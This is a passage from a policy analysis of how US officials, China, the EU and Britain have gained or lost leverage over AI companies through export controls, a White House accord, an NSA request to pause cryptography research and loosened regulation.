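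The companies accepted few new obligations. California's SB 53 already required large developers to publish safety frameworks, and Anthropic had promised two weeks earlier to let outside evaluators work inside the company. The independent board committee may be new for some of the other companies. The accord could gain some legal force indirectly, because a company that falsely tells the public it follows the four layers might be sued for deception.

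Amodei signed but called the accord only "a start". David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to Trump's leadership. Amodei and several other signatories had called for a coordinated slowdown that month, and Trump had rejected it. The accord is weak evidence that rivalry with China lets companies resist the government, because some of the companies had asked for more restraint than Trump was willing to impose.

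### The request to pause code-breaking research

The administration was more willing to slow the companies down when it feared that China might steal the results. Since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had been telling the National Security Agency (NSA) and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies had not broken commonly used encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough compute.

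The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency, according to a New York Times report summarised by Faisal (2026) in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. Intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work and use it to break encryption, VandeHei wrote. It was unclear whether all the companies had paused.

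OpenAI and Anthropic answered the reports on 5 December with a joint statement saying that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption protecting the internet. The weaknesses did not affect the new standards designed to withstand quantum computers and posed no immediate threat. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

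The White House promoted the statement, along with one from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who called cooperation between the companies and the government "essential to America's commercial leadership and our national security". On 8 December the NSA disputed reports that it had requested a pause and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The public accounts conflict, but both could be roughly true if the agency asked for a halt to one narrow line of research and did not regard that as slowing AI.

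If the request was real, officials who reject a general slowdown because of China may want a specific one for the same reason. A method for breaking encryption could help whoever stole it, and American banks, companies and agencies have a lot of encrypted information to lose. People who argue from competition usually assume that an American discovery helps America. But Chinese researchers may also find the same weaknesses on their own. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued against slowing the research because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories.

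The NSA has persuaded researchers to cooperate before. In the early 1980s, after a dispute over whether it could restrict academic work on codes, many American cryptographers agreed to let the agency review their papers before publication, though they could ignore its advice. The arrangement depended on trust, and it became less important as research spread abroad.

OpenAI and Anthropic also had their own reasons to cooperate. They had brought the discoveries to the government themselves, neither company earns much from breaking codes, and publishing a usable attack on bank encryption would have been a disaster for them. Their restrictions on access to the findings are therefore weak evidence that the NSA can make AI companies act against their wishes.

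VandeHei goes further, writing that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several, in something "like a secret regulatory regime". If he is right, the testing that Trump's June order calls voluntary is close to compulsory in practice, and its secrecy would make it hard for courts or Congress to check. He does not name the models or say what would have happened to a company that refused.

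### Who gave way

| Case | What officials wanted | How they pressed for it | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's contract | Use of Claude for any lawful purpose | Threat to compel supply, then a supply-chain risk designation | Anthropic refused and lost the Pentagon's business. Courts disagree on the designation. |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No access for foreign nationals | Export-control directive | Anthropic switched off both models. Officials lifted the controls after 18 days. |
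| H20 and H200 sales | A share of the revenue from China | Control over export licences | Nvidia agreed to pay and regained permission to sell. |
| Chip bills | Tighter limits on sales to China | Legislation | Nvidia helped defeat one bill in 2025. Congress was close to passing three others. |
| White House accord | Better internal controls and audits | A voluntary agreement | Six companies signed. They took on no new legal duties. |
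| Code-breaking research | A pause, according to press reports | A private request | OpenAI and Anthropic restricted access to their findings. They did not announce a pause. |

Anthropic's two disputes are the most useful comparison because the company, the administration and the year were the same. The designation threatened to cost Anthropic more than an 18-day suspension would, yet the company resisted the designation and obeyed the suspension. The bargaining model explains the difference by what complying required. In the designation dispute, Amodei would have had to abandon a public commitment on surveillance and weapons, and might have lost staff who had joined because of such commitments. Obeying the suspension meant losing sales but required no change of principle. Severe penalties may therefore do little to sway a company that cares about more than money.

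The Pentagon's threat may still have worked on other companies. OpenAI accepted the wording that Anthropic had rejected, and even before the ultimatum a senior official was confident that Google and xAI would accept it too. We cannot tell how much fear influenced the companies, because all three wanted the business and some may never have objected to the terms.

Rivalry with China increased the government's power over AI companies mainly by giving it laws it could use quickly. The Commerce Department could stop foreign access to a model within days because Congress had written strict export controls for weapons and sensitive technology. Officials had no comparable power to order a safety test. They also won more concessions from companies whose behaviour looked helpful to China than from companies that could present themselves as defending America. Nvidia's image shifted from defending America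 towards helping China in a single month.

Foreign competition protected Nvidia from government pressure for longer than it protected Anthropic, although both companies could claim to be essential to the American lead. Trump listened to Huang, while many of Trump's supporters regarded Amodei as an enemy. Personal relations with Trump explain at least part of the difference, so a future president might treat the two companies differently.

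None of the six cases tested whether Washington could make the whole industry accept a burdensome safety rule. The Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions on its use of Claude, Congress wanted to keep chips from China, and the accord contained few new requests. Amodei's proposed wait between models would apply to all the leading companies at once, so the government could not respond to a refusal by switching to a competitor, as it did when it replaced Claude with OpenAI's models.

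## How China, the European Union and Britain treat their own AI companies

Rivalry with China has made US officials slow to impose safety rules on AI companies but quick to use trade and security powers over them. China, the European Union and Britain also face foreign competition. If competition generally has these effects, all three should have loosened their rules on domestic AI companies and gained more control over them. China has done both, though it has also added new restraints. The EU and Britain fit the pattern less well, partly because the companies they most want to influence are American.

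### How China's crackdown ended

Chinese regulators punished the country's biggest technology companies from late 2020 through 2022. In November 2020 they stopped the financial company Ant Group from selling shares worth about $34 billion, shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in a speech. In 2021 they fined Alibaba, which Ma also founded, $2.8 billion for abusing its market power. In 2022 they fined the ride-hailing company Didi $1.2 billion over its handling of data.

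Chinese state bodies also took 1% stakes in subsidiaries of Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The ByteDance stake came with a seat on the subsidiary's board, so it probably gave officials more control than a 5% stake in OpenAI would give the US government.

Rivalry with America does little to explain the crackdown and only partly explains why it ended. The Communist Party's leaders promised to support internet platforms in April 2022, when lockdowns and a property slump were hurting the economy. America imposed broad chip controls almost six months later, and ChatGPT was released in November. Competition with America gave Chinese officials another reason to continue a policy they had already chosen.

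The effect of competition is easier to see in China's rules on generative AI. The internet regulator published a draft in April 2023, when Chinese companies were rushing to build their own versions of ChatGPT. Businesses and academics objected that some of the requirements were impossible to meet, and the final rules, which took effect that August, were much milder.

| Subject | April 2023 draft | Final rules |
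|---|---|---|
| Scope | Development as well as use | Services offered to the public in mainland China |
| Training data | Developers must guarantee that it is accurate | Developers must take effective steps to make it more accurate |
| Forbidden output | Retrain the model within three months | Remove the material promptly and correct the model, with no fixed deadline |
| Users' identities | Companies must collect real names | No such requirement in these rules |
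| Penalties | Fines of up to 100,000 yuan, about $14,000 | Penalties under existing laws |

The economic planning agency and the science ministry joined the internet regulator in issuing the final text, which may be why it puts more emphasis on encouraging innovation. But the government kept its political controls: models must still uphold "core socialist values", and services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register.

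A Chinese technical standard from February 2024 requires developers to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a sample of harmless ones. By March 2025, 346 services had registered.

Chinese companies have therefore worked for three years under something close to compulsory approval before release, and they have stayed within months of their American rivals. Many American opponents of regulation say such a requirement would make the United States lose the AI race. The Chinese tests mostly check for forbidden content, which is easier than finding out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Companies can also train their next model while they wait. Even so, China's experience is evidence that an approval requirement need not be ruinous if officials apply it quickly.

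### What Beijing wants in return

On 17 February 2025, four weeks after DeepSeek released R1, Xi Jinping met the heads of leading private companies. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng attended, as did Jack Ma, who had largely disappeared from public life after the Ant affair. Xi told them it was an excellent time for private business to show what it could do. In April the legislature passed a law to protect private companies. The government also left a general AI law out of its 2025 legislative plan, after including one in the two previous plans.

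In return for this support, Xi's government wants AI put to work in manufacturing, health care, drug discovery, education and government services, according to Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who testified to Congress in April 2026. One of the main targets of China's new $138 billion national venture fund is "embodied AI", which means robots and other machines that act in the physical world.

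These aims make it easier for Beijing to accept delays at its leading laboratories. A delay to the next DeepSeek model matters less to a government that mainly wants cheap AI in its factories than to one that expects whichever country reaches AGI first to dominate the rest.

The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train R1's successor on Huawei chips. The training runs repeatedly failed, which delayed the model, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and lost ground to its Chinese competitors. In September China's internet regulator told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop ordering a chip that Nvidia had designed for China. Two months later Reuters reported that Beijing was requiring new data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips.

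Beijing has been willing to slow down its own companies to reduce their dependence on American suppliers, which runs contrary to the competition argument. American export controls are the main reason this dependence worries Beijing so much. Chan says the controls turned self-sufficiency in chips into "a Manhattan Project-like program", and he thinks they have pushed Chinese AI developers into working closely with Huawei and other domestic chipmakers. A developer that relies on Chinese chipmakers will find it harder to refuse a request from Beijing.

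### Keeping staff and models at home

Chinese officials also require top AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before they travel abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). Some have had to hand their passports to their employers, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. In September, Bloomberg found that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now needed permission too, even for short trips. Newtalk, a Taiwanese news site, noted in its summary that this was not a complete travel ban and might not apply to every restricted employee's family.

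Most of these curbs seem to be informal, but rules that took effect on 15 September 2026 give officials a clearer legal power to stop citizens from leaving the country if they break technology export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security (ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026)). China's internet regulator said the rules were aimed at people involved in illegal activity and would not affect ordinary travellers.

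The travel limits help Beijing keep its researchers, but they may also drive some away. A talented student who expects to lose the freedom to travel after joining DeepSeek has a reason to leave China early and work for an American company.

Beijing may also restrict the models themselves. In mid-2026 the commerce ministry met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including unreleased ones. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported that officials also discussed treating the theft or leak of AI technology as a national security offence and limiting who could fund AI startups.

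On 16 October the ministry published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of export bans and restrictions. According to *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, by the Associated Press's Chan Ho-him (2026), the draft would bar companies from exporting the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data. It would also let the government restrict exports of models with at least 2 trillion parameters or certain world-leading abilities. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both have more than 2 trillion parameters.

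The draft has large exemptions. Chinese companies could still sell foreigners access to their models through apps and websites, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), and technology that is already public would stay outside the controls. Open-source exports would get simplified licensing. But a company might still need a licence to publish a new model above the threshold, which would give officials a say over each important open release.

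The public consultation closed on 15 November, and the ministry does not appear to have published a final version by early December. If Beijing starts holding back its strongest open models, that will weaken Swanson's argument that American limits are futile because anyone can download a Chinese equivalent.

### Manus tries to leave

Manus, a Chinese startup that makes AI agents, tried to distance itself from China. In May 2025 it raised $75 million in a round led by the American investment firm Benchmark. It then closed its Chinese offices, dismissed staff and moved to Singapore, partly to avoid American limits on investing in Chinese AI companies, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026). In December Meta bought it for more than $2 billion.

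In April 2026 China's state planning agency ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus. By June Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus (Lee, 2026, *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order*). Manus announced in August that it would be independent again, and it planned to delete some users' data on 24 August (Stanciuc, 2026, *'Independent company': Manus leaves Meta after China block*).

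Beijing had several ways to press Meta over Manus, a business in Singapore. Meta earned more than $18 billion from advertisers based in China in 2024, and Chinese officials were investigating whether Manus had broken export control law. Manus had moved its offices and staff abroad, but Beijing still had power over it, as other Chinese founders have probably noticed. Such a move is supposed to strengthen a company's bargaining position, as HSBC's foreign business did in 2008.

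US investment limits contributed to this outcome by giving Manus a reason to leave China. The company's departure and sale alarmed Chinese officials, who then tightened their control over foreign deals, with new rules on overseas investment in June.

### Did American pressure change Beijing's policy?

American pressure has contributed to both looser and stricter policy in China. Beijing has become more relaxed about how AI companies build and sell products within the country, except for political content, but much stricter about what leaves the country and whose chips companies use. The domestic economy was also a major reason for the relaxation. The stricter policy is hard to explain without the United States, because American chip controls, American investment limits and the sale of Manus to an American company all made officials worry about depending on America or losing technology to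 it.

China's commerce ministry said the October draft did not target any country and that it had routinely updated its export list since 2001, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026). An earlier update makes the denial hard to accept. In August 2020, while Trump was trying to force ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China added recommendation algorithms to the list, which gave it a veto over the sale.

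Chinese officials also have their own reasons to watch AI companies closely. According to InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site, Gizmodo reported in September that China's internet regulator was examining whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their users' queries to Claude. The government is probably more worried about Chinese users' data reaching America than about distillation, but an investigation could discourage both.

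### Europe's case for loosening

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, published a report on Europe's competitiveness for the European Commission. He found that only four of the world's 50 biggest technology companies were European. About 30% of the European startups that reached a value of $1 billion between 2008 and 2021 had moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States.

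Draghi criticised the EU for having around 100 technology laws and warned that the AI Act, its main AI law, overlapped with the GDPR. He also blamed weak capital markets, expensive energy and the divisions between national markets for holding Europe back. Americans who use Europe as a warning against regulation tend to leave out these other causes. Draghi estimated that Europe needed an extra €750 billion to €800 billion of investment a year.

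The Commission made its first big retreat in February 2025, when it announced that it would withdraw a proposed AI liability directive. The directive would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by AI. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had led to the harm. The Commission said it saw no prospect of agreement between governments and the European Parliament.

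The announcement came within a day of Vance's speech in Paris, but the Commission must have prepared it earlier. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, denied that American pressure was the reason. Constantin's claim that Europe had reached the same conclusion as Sacks about liability overstates the similarity, because the EU gave up one liability law but kept its strict product liability rules and the AI Act.

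### What the digital omnibus changed

The EU next retreated on the AI Act itself. In September 2025, Draghi called for a pause in its rules on high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, and in November the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus" that would delay them. Parliament approved the AI part on 16 June 2026 and added a ban on apps that produce fake nude images of people, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the member states' governments gave final approval at the end of the month.

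| Part of the AI Act | Original start | After the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged, with the new ban added |
| Duties on makers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Rules on high-risk uses, for instance in hiring, schools and policing | August 2026 | December 2027 |
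| Rules on high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |

Companies will still have to manage risks, check data quality and arrange human oversight for high-risk uses once the rules apply (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The omnibus also simplified some duties for smaller organisations, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. The law professor Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes "more cosmetic than real". She had wanted the EU to reduce the demands on high-risk systems, and thought it had only delayed them.

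The delay had a practical cause as well as a competitive one. European standards bodies were late in writing the technical standards that companies would use to comply, so starting on time would have left many businesses unsure what the law required.

Most of the relief goes to the banks, hospitals and employers that use AI and to the companies that sell them specialised systems. Frontier AI companies, nearly all of them American, gain little. They still have to document their models and have a copyright policy, and makers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report incidents. In August 2026, just as the EU was loosening its rules for other businesses, the Commission gained the power to fine frontier companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover for breaking these rules.

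### What Mistral asked for

Mistral, a French company founded in 2023, is the EU's best-known developer of general-purpose models. While governments were negotiating the AI Act in late 2023, it lobbied against binding duties on such models. Its advisers included Cédric O, a former French digital minister. France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead, but the final law kept the duties and gave open-source models only some exemptions.

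In February 2024, weeks after governments had agreed on the text of the AI Act, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which also made a small investment in the company. This was awkward for officials who had defended Mistral as a European alternative to American companies. Several members of the European Parliament complained that Mistral had used talk of European independence to get weaker rules while negotiating with Microsoft.

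In July 2025 Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, joined the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, in asking for a two-year pause in the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses and general-purpose models. The Commission refused at first, then granted 16 months on most of the high-risk rules but no pause on the duties for general-purpose models, which matter most to Mistral. By then Mistral had signed the Commission's voluntary code of practice, which explains how to meet those duties, so it evidently found them acceptable.

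European governments have gained some influence over Mistral as customers and investors. France's public investment bank owns shares in it, and the French armed forces ministry agreed in late 2025 to use its models. But Mistral also has American investors, and France has mostly used its position to defend the company, since a government with only one serious AI company can't easily threaten it.

### Britain's missing bill

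Britain's Labour Party won the July 2024 election after promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for Parliament, said ministers would seek suitable legislation but did not include an AI bill. That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he would turn the companies' voluntary promises on safety testing into law within about a year.

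The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the AI bill, partly because they wanted to stay aligned with the Trump administration. In June they delayed it by at least another year to prepare a broader bill that would also cover copyright. No law specifically for frontier AI companies appears to have passed by early December 2026, so Britain still relies on voluntary testing and on regulators whose powers mostly predate these models.

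The government had also renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after Britain and America declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration. Kyle said the institute would concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, not on bias or freedom of speech. The new name suited Washington, which dropped "safety" from its own institute's name in June. The British institute's work changed less than the new name might suggest, since security risks had been a large part of it from the start.

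The institute has far more money than its American counterpart, but it cannot compel a company to hand over a model. Companies cooperate because its experts are useful to them and because they want good relations with the government. If a company thought a test would delay an important release, Britain would have few ways to make it cooperate.

London-based DeepMind, Britain's most important AI laboratory, has belonged to the American company Google since 2014, when Britain had no general law for screening foreign takeovers on security grounds. Since January 2022, companies in sensitive parts of 17 sectors, including AI, have had to notify the government of many such deals, and ministers can block them. This gives Britain more control over future sales of companies like DeepMind, but it doesn't let the government decide where Google trains its models or when it releases them.

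### The four governments compared

| Government | Rules on domestic AI companies | Hold over those companies |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Looser at federal level, though some states added duties | Grew, mainly through export controls and defence purchasing |
| China | Looser on platforms and generative AI, tighter on exports, travel and chips | Grew the most |
| European Union | Later for high-risk uses, largely unchanged for frontier models | Grew over American companies but only a little over Mistral |
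| Britain | Few rules to loosen, and the promised bill did not arrive | Changed little, apart from the power to block takeovers |

China and the United States have both loosened some rules on what their companies do at home while gaining more control over what foreigners can get. But an American company can take the government to court, as Anthropic did, and California can pass a safety law that the president dislikes. Chinese companies have no comparable protection, so Beijing can get most of what it wants without announcing a rule.

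The United States is Europe's ally as well as its main competitor in AI. European leaders fear dependence on American technology and the loss of talent and tax revenue, but hardly any fear an attack by the United States. That makes it harder for them to justify the kind of emergency security powers that Washington and Beijing use.

An ally can also object when a government regulates the ally's companies, and it has more ways to apply pressure than a rival does. In November 2025 Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, linked lower tariffs on European steel and aluminium to changes in the EU's digital rules. A month later the United States suspended a technology agreement with Britain over trade disputes, including one about Britain's digital services tax. China probably could not have changed American AI rules through similar pressure.

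Relying on an ally for AI is also risky, because Washington's June order cutting off foreign users of Anthropic's strongest models applied to Europeans too. The Straits Times reported that in early July, after officials had lifted the controls on Fable, Mythos was still available only to some trusted American organisations. The cutoff gives European governments good reason to pay for a domestic alternative, even a weaker one, and to treat the company that builds it leniently.

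A country with few frontier companies can impose strict rules with less burden on its own industry, since most of the companies that have to comply are foreign. But foreign companies can also keep their products out of the country. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its new multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because of unpredictable regulation. A year later it refused to sign the code of practice, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. The EU has about 450 million people, too many customers for most AI companies to give up. Britain has about 69 million, so a British law much stricter than the EU's would give companies more reason to release their models there last.
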